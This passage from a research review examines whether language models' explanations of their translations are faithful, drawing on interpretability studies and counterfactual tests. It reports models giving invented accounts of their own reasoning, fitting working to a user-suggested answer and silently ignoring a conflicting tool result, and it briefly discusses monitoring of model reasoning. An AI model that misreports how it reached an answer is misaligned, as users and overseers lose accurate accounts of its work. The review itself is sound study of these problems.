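Anthropic has evidence for something closer to the second possibility. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The researchers built a more readable approximation of the network out of 30 million *features*, patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognizable concept, and traced which features influenced which. They then tested the resulting hypotheses by changing the features in the real model.

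In one case, the model completes a sentence with the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese. Much of the processing is the same in all three languages. One group of features represents smallness and another represents oppositeness, and together they activate features for largeness. Separate features track the language of the prompt and select the word for "large" in that language.

The researchers could change the relation (opposite or synonym), the concept or the language while keeping the other two. When they swapped in features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym of "small" in each language. When they swapped smallness for heat, it gave the opposite of "hot". The replacement features in both swaps came from English prompts but worked in French and Chinese, which is hard to explain unless the three languages share the representation. Changing the language features changed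 the language of the answer. The synonym swap required an unnaturally strong activation, six times the normal level.

The task here was finding opposites rather than translating, but this separation of language from content matches what Lasnier and colleagues found with different models and a different method, which makes both results more credible.

English has a special position in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The shared features for "large" often have stronger direct connections to the English word, while words in other languages depend more on additional language-specific features. Lindsey and colleagues describe a multilingual representation with English as the default output. This could also produce the resemblance that Zhang and colleagues measured, even if the model doesn't translate through an English word. But Llama 2, an older model trained mostly on English, may well rely on English more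 heavily.

### Planned words and invented methods

In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" are already active at the line break, before the model has written any of the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" there changes both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. The researchers also inserted a different planned word in 25 poems, and the new line ended with that word in 70% of cases.

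A model may also need to plan ahead when it translates. Spanish articles match the gender of their nouns, as in *el plumón* and *la plumilla*, so writing the article largely commits a model to one of these nouns. A model translating without a reasoning trace may therefore have settled on the noun at least one token before writing it, possibly much earlier. The poem experiment shows that a model can plan words in advance, though Lindsey and colleagues found signs of planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

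The clearest example of an invented explanation in "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" is Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds 36 and 59. Inside the model, one pathway estimates that the total is near 92, while another works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two gives the correct answer, 95. When a user asks how it got the answer, the model instead describes the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

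This is very close to what happens when a user asks why a translation says *plumilla*. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to calculate by one process and learns to explain calculations by another, from the explanations in its training data. The same is presumably true of translation, since a model can learn from dictionaries and translators' notes how people justify their word choices. However, the model in this experiment is two years old, and a sum is an easy case because the textbook explanation is well known.

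The explanation of the sum came after the answer, but Anthropic also reports a case in which Claude fitted its written working to an answer the user had suggested. A reader of Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* compared this to the way Claude plans rhymes. In both cases, Claude picks the end point first, whether the last word of a line or the number the calculation should reach, and then finds a line or steps that lead there.

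Looking inside the network can show whether a model reasoned towards its answer or backwards from it, which a hint test can't. For example, a client might write "I'd use *pollito*", and the trace might weigh up register and arrive at *pollito*. If the model worked backwards from the client's suggestion, it would have chosen the word first and the remark about register second, and editing the remark could still affect the output.

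Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. Even in those, they say, it captures only a small fraction of what the model does. The method also takes attention patterns as given, without explaining them, so it missed a crucial step that ran through attention in the French version of the "small" prompt. The attention-head studies do examine that part of the network, but they don't identify concepts such as smallness.

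### Turning activity into text

Tracing features takes expert work for every prompt. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained models to describe the activity in words instead. The method uses two models, both starting as copies of the one under study. The first, $AV$, receives the activations $h$ at a single token and writes a short description. The second, $AR$, sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the original numbers. Training reduces the average error,

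$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - AR(AV(h)) \rVert^2\right]$$

A description scores well if it contains enough information to rebuild the activations. The versions the researchers evaluated recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The formula has no term for whether a description is true, although true statements should generally improve the score.

The researchers repeated the carrot poem with Claude Opus 4.6, and the description of the activations at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse and adjusting related words. They then converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the network. The poem then sometimes ended with "a ferocious mouse". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

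In one of their cases, early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered an English prompt in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to that language well before the model wrote any of it, and suggested that the model had taken the user for a non-native speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had been left in its original language. So the tool helped find a real cause, which, as with the language heads, concerned which language to write in.

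In another case, the model calculated a sum as 491, then called a tool rigged to return 492. It reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model was relying on its earlier answer, and tracing the features supported this. A translation model might treat a glossary lookup the same way if it had already chosen a word while reading the source.

The descriptions also contain false statements about the text at what the researchers call a substantial rate, which more training didn't reduce. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. General themes are more reliable than names and quotations, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. These checks cover only claims about the input text, and nobody has a comparable way to score claims about what the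 model was thinking.

A description of this kind is therefore also an explanation written by a language model, and can be plausible without being faithful. Its advantages over an ordinary after-the-fact explanation are that the model that writes it has access to the activations, and that researchers can edit the description, feed it back and see whether the output changes.

Such a description, taken from Qwen3-8B just before it writes *plumilla*, might mention pens, which would suggest that the model had misread the phrase, or feathers, which would suggest that it understood the phrase but picked the wrong Spanish word. The tool might get this right, because pens and feathers are different themes. Why the model chose *plumilla* over *plumón* among the words related to feathers is a finer detail, and the descriptions fail most often on details.

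### What a model can report

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, argue that a model can report only a small part of its internal activity, and that a much larger amount of its processing is automatic. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that each reportable pattern of activity is linked to a particular word and can be active without the model writing that word. When someone asks Claude what it is thinking about, its answer tends to match these patterns.

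If translation works this way too, a model could correctly report that it was representing the concept of feathers without having access to whatever made one Spanish noun likelier than another. Its explanation of the word choice would then be a guess. This is speculation, but it would fit the sum, where Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the right answer but described the wrong method.

The technique for finding these patterns is improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably detects the intermediate concepts a model uses, though they ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results from a lab meeting. They released the code and a public demonstration, so researchers outside Anthropic could try it on translations by open-weight models.

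Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely, which has proven difficult, and toward work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced a similar change at Google DeepMind. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn a network's activity into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The monitors look for misbehaviour, a much coarser target than the choice between two nouns in a translation.

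Lindsey also argues that better tools are needed soon, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the same happens in translation, traces will contain less of what determined the wording. Outsiders can't make up for that by looking inside the leading closed models, because every method described here needs the activations, which the companies don't release.

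## How an explanation of a translation could be checked

Users can check much of an explanation without access to the network or the full trace. They can look words up, compare the explanation with the translation, and change the source sentence to see whether the translation changes too. Most explanations mix several kinds of claim, and each kind needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | Rough cost | What passing shows |
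|---|---|---|---|
| "*Plumón* means down feathers" | Look it up in a dictionary | A minute | The claim is true of Spanish |
| "This is the usual French term" | Search a large collection of French texts in the field | Minutes to hours, and some French | The claim is true of French usage |
| "This noun is the subject" | Compare it with a sentence that a linguist has parsed | Low if a parse exists, high if not | The grammatical analysis is right |
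| "I'll use the client's term" | Search the translation for the term | Seconds | The output matches the statement |
| "I wrote *elle* because 'it' means the cup" | Change the cup in the source and translate again, many times | Hundreds of short translations | The cup influenced the pronoun |
| "This sounds more natural" | Show both versions to native readers without saying which is which | Dozens of readers | Readers agree |

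The first four tests establish that a claim is grounded. An explanation can pass all of them and still be unfaithful, because only the test with the cup checks what caused the translation.

### A guide with blanks

Claims about grammar are hard to check when a model words them freely. In *Reasoning over Grammar*, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026) used software to write the grammatical analysis and had the model supply only the meanings. They tested translation into English from Xibe, which has around 30,000 native speakers in northwest China, and Chintang, which has around 5,000 speakers in Nepal. Both languages have treebanks, which are collections of sentences where each word is labelled with its grammatical form and the word it depends on.

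The software works through a sentence from its smallest phrases up to the whole. At each step it describes the words and how they relate, inserts any relevant rule from a bank of about 80 per language, and leaves a blank for the meaning of the word or phrase. The model gets this guide with dictionary entries for every word, fills in the blanks in order, and then translates the sentence. For comparison, the researchers gave the models the same dictionary entries and rules as a plain list.

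These are scores out of 100 from a language model that compared each translation with a reference:

| Model | Xibe, list | Xibe, guide | Chintang, list | Chintang, guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 42.9 | 39.5 | 31.8 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.0 | 43.2 | 24.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.6 | 48.7 | 32.9 | 52.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 59.7 | 63.3 | 43.2 | 65.1 |

The guide clearly helped, especially in Chintang. Replacing each Chintang word with its first English meaning in the dictionary scored 35.2, and five of the six models did worse when they had only the list.

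The step-by-step guide shows which word depends on which and the list doesn't, although Pei and colleagues describe the two prompts as containing the same linguistic information. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra information and not from the layout.

Every step in such a guide can be checked, the grammar against the treebank and the single-word blanks against the meanings the dictionary allows. Pei and colleagues also found that translations tended to be worse when blanks were filled wrongly. This is only a correlation, since a difficult sentence could cause both, but a researcher could test for causation by putting a wrong meaning in a blank.

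The results were much worse when the models had to write the analysis themselves. The researchers showed another model the finished translation, had it fill in the blanks, and trained smaller models on the completed traces. The trained models learned the format quickly but often got the sentence structure and word senses wrong. On Chintang, Qwen3-8B scored 26.4 after this training, compared with 28.7 after training on translations alone and 45.6 with the ready-made guide. Reinforcement learning made little difference.

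A reader who saw only the layout couldn't tell the reliable analysis from the imitation. Pei and colleagues also point out that the structure of the traces comes from their template and doesn't mirror the model's own reasoning. The guide also needs an accurate parse of each new sentence, which isn't available for many languages with little text.

### Other meanings of "faithful"

Some models explain what is wrong with a translation instead of how it came about. An early one was *xTower* (Treviso, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2024), which learned from GPT-4's explanations of errors that people had marked. According to one of these explanations, *Lawinenschilder* is the wrong German translation of "avalanche beacons" because it means avalanche signs, whereas beacons are devices for finding people under snow. Readers can confirm this in a dictionary, but they still won't know why the translating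 model chose the word for signs.

Human raters scored how well xTower's explanations related to the marked errors, on a scale up to 6. The averages were 4.4 for English–German and 4.3 for Chinese–English when people had marked the errors, but 3.5 and 3.4 when XCOMET had marked them. XCOMET sometimes marks correct words as errors, and xTower might then produce nonsense or stock advice about style. Overall, 26.8% of explanations misidentified the error or offered only generic suggestions. Raters also found the explanations helpful for understanding errors, but Treviso and colleagues asked them only about human-marked errors whose explanations had already scored well.

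Remedy-R, a newer model, doesn't need anyone to mark errors first. It writes an analysis of a translation's accuracy, fluency and completeness, then gives a score out of 100. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) report in *Remedy-R* that the model's three sizes had faithfulness scores between 76.9 and 79.5. They got these scores by showing GPT-4o-mini the source, the translation and the analysis, and asking how well the source and translation supported the analysis.

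In this report's terms, that measures grounding. Suppose Remedy-R marked down every long translation and then wrote accurate comments about the mistakes it found. GPT-4o-mini would still rate the comments highly, because it has no information about what produced the score. The training doesn't prevent this either, because the reward depends only on how well Remedy-R's rankings and scores match people's.

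Tan and colleagues also had models revise their translations using Remedy-R's analysis. Qwen2.5-14B's average XCOMET score was 68.2 for its first attempts, 70.4 when it revised them without help, 71.0 with xTower's explanations and 71.6 with Remedy-R's. Most of the gain came from having a second try. The analysis was also useful, but that doesn't show it was faithful.

The benchmark *C2-Faith* (2026) uses "faithful" in a different sense. It tests whether language models can spot a reasoning step that doesn't fit its context or notice missing steps. These checks are useful for assessing an argument, but they don't show whether the argument produced the answer.

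*Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) has a promising format for human judgments that could be compared with a model's explanations. Annotators wrote short remarks that named the wrong words in a translation and the type of error, such as a mistranslation or an addition. A researcher can compare such remarks with a model's explanation fairly directly, which is harder with a rating of the explanation's helpfulness.

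### Changing what the model was asked

Testing a claim about a cause requires changing the supposed cause. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations often cited skills, personality and age, but never gender. When the researchers swapped the two candidates' genders and changed nothing else, GPT-3.5 still chose the woman 70% of the time. If gender hadn't mattered, it should have kept choosing the 26-year-old, who was now a man.

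Their full method does this for every factor in a question. A helper model lists the factors and writes versions of the question in which one of them is different or missing. The researchers then collect 50 answers to each version, with explanations, and calculate two scores per factor. The causal effect of a factor $C$ on the answer $Y$ to question $x$ is

$$CE(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'|} \sum_{c' \in \mathbb{C}'} D_{KL}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

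Here $\mathbb{C}'$ is the set of alternative values of the factor, and $x_{c \to c'}$ is the question with the original value $c$ changed to $c'$. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the edit leaves the distribution of answers unchanged, and grows as the distributions before and after the edit diverge. The second score, the explanation-implied effect, is how often the explanations cite the factor as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two sets of scores, so it is high when explanations mostly cite the factors that affect the answers.

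The three models tested are now old. On questions about social stereotypes they scored between 0.56 and 0.75, and on medical exam questions between 0.30 and 0.50. These figures are very uncertain because each task had only 30 questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's medical score of 0.30, for example, had a plausible range of 0.01 to 0.59.

The individual factors are more informative than the overall score. In one medical question, the patient's mental state had the largest effect on Claude's answers, at 0.32, but its explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned the vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. Explanations can also score well overall while leaving out an influential factor. On a question about which of two volunteers was incompetent, GPT-3.5 scored 0.72, even though its explanations almost never mentioned the volunteers' wealth, which clearly affected its answers.

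The method needs a small set of possible answers, so it could work for a single choice within a sentence, such as *ils* or *elles* for "they", or formal or informal "you". It wouldn't work for the wording of a whole sentence.

### Did the context matter?

Matton and colleagues could only test factors that their helper model had listed. PECoRe, a tool introduced by Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, doesn't need a list. It first compares the model's probabilities for each word of a translation with and without the preceding sentences. For the words that depend on this context, it then estimates which earlier words were responsible by measuring how sensitive the result is to each one.

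The researchers applied it to small models built for translation, mostly from English into French. On a set of subtitles with ambiguous pronouns, the best model got 83% of the pronouns right. It got 58% right only when it had the context, and the other 25% right even without it, probably because it tends to default to the masculine. In a second, handwritten set, more than half of its correct pronouns didn't need the context. A model can therefore choose the correct pronoun, and correctly explain which noun it refers to, even if that noun didn't affect the choice.

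PECoRe also found causes that few people would think to test. One passage describes how a mob of market women forced the French king and Madam Elizabeth back to Paris, and continues with "they traveled back". The model correctly translated "they" as *ils* without the first sentence but as *elles* with it, and PECoRe traced this choice to the mention of the market women. In another passage, the model changed a match score from 26-00 to *26:00*, apparently because the previous sentence gave the time as 10:00.

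Sarti and colleagues evaluated PECoRe by checking whether it picked the words that human annotators had marked as relevant. This measures plausibility, and they avoid the word "faithfulness" because they consider it ambiguous. PECoRe's second step produces only an estimate, so a researcher should confirm it by editing the words it identifies. PECoRe needs access to the model's internals, but anyone who can use a translation model can edit the source.

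### A test for one French pronoun

Suppose a model translates "I put the cup on the table. It was empty." as *J'ai posé la tasse sur la table. Elle était vide.* It explains that it wrote *elle* because "it" refers to the cup, and *tasse* is feminine. The explanation is correct about French grammar and matches the translation. But *table* is feminine too, so the model could have written *elle* even if it had taken "it" to mean the table.

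Parts of this test already exist. *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?* (2024) replaced the noun that a pronoun refers to with a random noun of another gender, to see whether translation models used that noun when translating the pronoun. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) found that a pronoun earlier in a text can strongly affect which pronoun a model writes later, an influence that an explanation might easily omit. Asking the model to explain its choice as well would make this a test of faithfulness.

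The researcher should write down what the explanation predicts before running any tests. If the cup is the reason, changing it to a glass (*le verre*, masculine) should produce *il*, and changing the table to a desk (*le bureau*, also masculine) should make no difference. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) suggests grading explanations similarly, by how many such predictions prove correct.

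All the numbers in this table are invented. Each row stands for 100 translations.

| Source | *Elle* | *Il* | Other wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 94 | 2 | 4 |
| Unedited, run again | 92 | 3 | 5 |
| Cup → bottle (*la bouteille*, feminine) | 93 | 3 | 4 |
| Cup → glass | 30 | 65 | 5 |
| Table → desk | 70 | 25 | 5 |
| Cup → glass and table → desk | 3 | 92 | 5 |

The second unedited row shows how much the result varies when nothing changes, and the bottle row shows that swapping the noun doesn't by itself reduce *elle*. Changing the cup to a glass cuts *elle* from about 93 to 30, so the stated reason is a real cause. But changing the table, which the explanation didn't mention, also cuts it to 70, so the explanation is partly faithful but incomplete.

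The researcher should also read the explanations for the 30 translations in which the model wrote *elle* for a glass. If the explanations say the table was empty, they at least match the model's choices, including its mistakes. If they describe *verre* as feminine, the model is inventing a grammatical fact to justify a word it has already written.

### Noise and impure edits

With $p_1$ and $p_2$ as the shares of *elle* before and after an edit, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ as the numbers of translations, the margin of error on the difference is roughly

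$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

In the table, the difference is 23 points (93% minus 70%). Combining the two unedited sets gives a margin of error of about 10 points, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. With only 10 translations per version, the margin would be about 33 points, and the same difference could easily be chance.

If the model always chose the most likely word, the table's influence would be hidden, because that word would still be *elle*. With an open-weight model, the researcher could compare probabilities instead of counting outputs. A reasoning model would still need many runs, because the probability depends on the reasoning trace, which varies between runs.

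If an edit changes several things at once, more runs won't show which one made the difference. English nouns don't have French genders, so a researcher can't change the gender without changing the noun. A glass differs from a cup in meaning and in how often people mention it, and a cup on a desk suggests an office. The model might also translate "cup" as *gobelet*, which is masculine, so the researcher has to record the French noun as well as the pronoun.

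The best remedy is to use several replacements. The usual French words for a bowl, a bucket and a basket are masculine, while those for a bottle, a box and a suitcase are feminine. If the translation switches to *il* for the first group and keeps *elle* for the second, gender is the most likely reason. Matton and colleagues had the same difficulty with factors that tend to occur together, and their helper model sometimes made editing mistakes.

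The result also depends on how the text is edited. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested explanations that consist of highlighted words. They kept the highlighted words and either deleted the rest of the text or replaced it with words from other texts, then checked whether the highlighted words preserved the model's answer better than random words did. When one Llama model judged whether one sentence follows from another, the highlighted words did better than random ones 86% of the time with deletion and 43% with replacement. In nearly a third of the English deletion tests, they did worse.

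A pronoun test should therefore also include a version without the table, such as "I put the cup down. It was empty", and versions that change a few words that shouldn't matter. It should cover many sentences, because 100 translations of one sentence don't show how the model handles others. Translating six versions of each of 50 sentences 100 times means 30,000 short translations, which a company can afford but a user can't.

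Passing this test would show that the cup influenced the pronoun, but not that the model first worked out what "it" referred to and then applied a rule about gender, as its explanation implies.

### Who can do the checking

Bilingual reviewers can check the words, the grammar and whether the explanation matches the translation. They are also needed to check automatic judges, since GPT-5.2's flags were much less reliable in Spanish than in Urdu. But reviewers can't see what caused the model's output, even though rating forms sometimes ask them to judge this. For example, the guide in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) has annotators rate whether an explanation gives the main reason for a model's prediction. Basu and Chakraborty found no detectable relationship between faithfulness and how much the highlighted words overlapped with the words that people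 had marked as important.

Automatic judges cost little to run, but their quality varies a great deal, and overall accuracy can hide this. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, one judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time but was right about only 36% of the traces it flagged. A second judge agreed 87% of the time and was right about 80% of its flags. Quality also varied between versions of Remedy-R. Without a reference translation, the smallest version gave untranslated copies of the source an average of 90 out of 100, while the largest gave them about 1.

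People who read only one of the languages need help most. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied 452 people in a public museum and found that those who didn't know both languages often relied too much on translations because they couldn't evaluate them and had no alternative.

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested whether explanations help. They asked 73 English speakers with little Spanish to imagine passing on COVID-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Each person saw 20 translations, half of them with serious errors, and decided whether each was safe to share. They then saw one of four kinds of help and decided again:

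- **Error highlights** marked suspect words in the Spanish.
- **Explanations** were short assessments of the translation by Llama 3 70B.
- **Back-translations** showed the Spanish turned back into English.
- **Question tables** listed questions about the guidance, with answers from the original English and from the back-translation.

| Help | Correct decisions | Changed from right to wrong | Trust (1–5) |
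|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 64.7% | 10.0% | 3.89 |
| Explanations | 69.3% | 13.3% | 4.11 |
| Back-translations | 71.6% | 7.2% | 4.06 |
| Question tables | 76.5% | 7.8% | 4.22 |

Explanations improved people's decisions, but they also led people to change a right decision to a wrong one more often than any other kind of help did. People still rated them as helpful as the question tables. Across all four groups, people switched from right to wrong more often on good translations, so the usual mistake was to reject a good one.

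The study is limited because the researchers planted the errors, Llama 3 is old, and its explanations assessed the translation without giving reasons for its wording. Still, the results suggest that giving people something to compare works better than giving them a verdict. For the chick's down, a question table might ask what covers the chick and show the answers "down" and "quill" side by side. The table would still miss any error that the back-translation reverses.

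Someone who reads only Spanish couldn't use an English back-translation. Ki and colleagues suggest writing the explanations and questions in the reader's language, but they haven't tested this.

A user can also try a rough version of the pronoun test without special access, by changing "cup" to "glass" and translating a few times. This may expose a badly wrong explanation, but a few runs aren't enough to confirm that an explanation is good.

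### Selective, faithful and structured

Bao and Carpuat propose that translation reasoning should be *selective* (a model reasons only when a sentence warrants it), *faithful* (the translation can reflect the decisions in the trace) and *structured* around subtasks that someone can verify. They didn't build or test such a system.

Selective reasoning would make checking much easier. Readers are unlikely to check the claims in 39 sentences of reasoning about one sentence of text, but they might check those in two. Deciding which sentences of the text need reasoning is difficult. A model that misreads "down" without noticing the ambiguity wouldn't reason about it, and the reader would get no explanation where one was most needed. The newest models also translate better with reasoning on, so restricting it could lower translation quality. A product could instead let the model reason freely and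 explain only a few risky choices, such as pronouns, glossary terms and words with several meanings, but each explanation would need its own test.

The second requirement, that the translation reflect the trace, is weaker than it sounds because checking it only means comparing two texts. The comparison would catch the garbled *haciéndose pasar por si*. But the *plumilla* trace would pass, because its decision did reach the translation, and so would a trace written to justify a word the model had already chosen. A system that enforced agreement might even change a correct translation to match a mistaken trace. To test whether the trace explains the translation, the requirement should include editing the source, as in the pronoun test, and editing the trace.

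Structure has the best evidence behind it. When given a reliable analysis to follow, all but the smallest model in *Reasoning over Grammar* translated better in both languages, and a reader could check each step. But the models that had to produce the analysis themselves made many errors, even with the same structure. Structure makes mistakes easier to find but doesn't prevent them, so it is most useful when something other than the model supplies the facts. For the chick's down, a dictionary could list the senses of "down" with their Spanish equivalents, and the model would only have to choose one. It could still choose the wrong sense, but a user who knows no Spanish could see the mistake.
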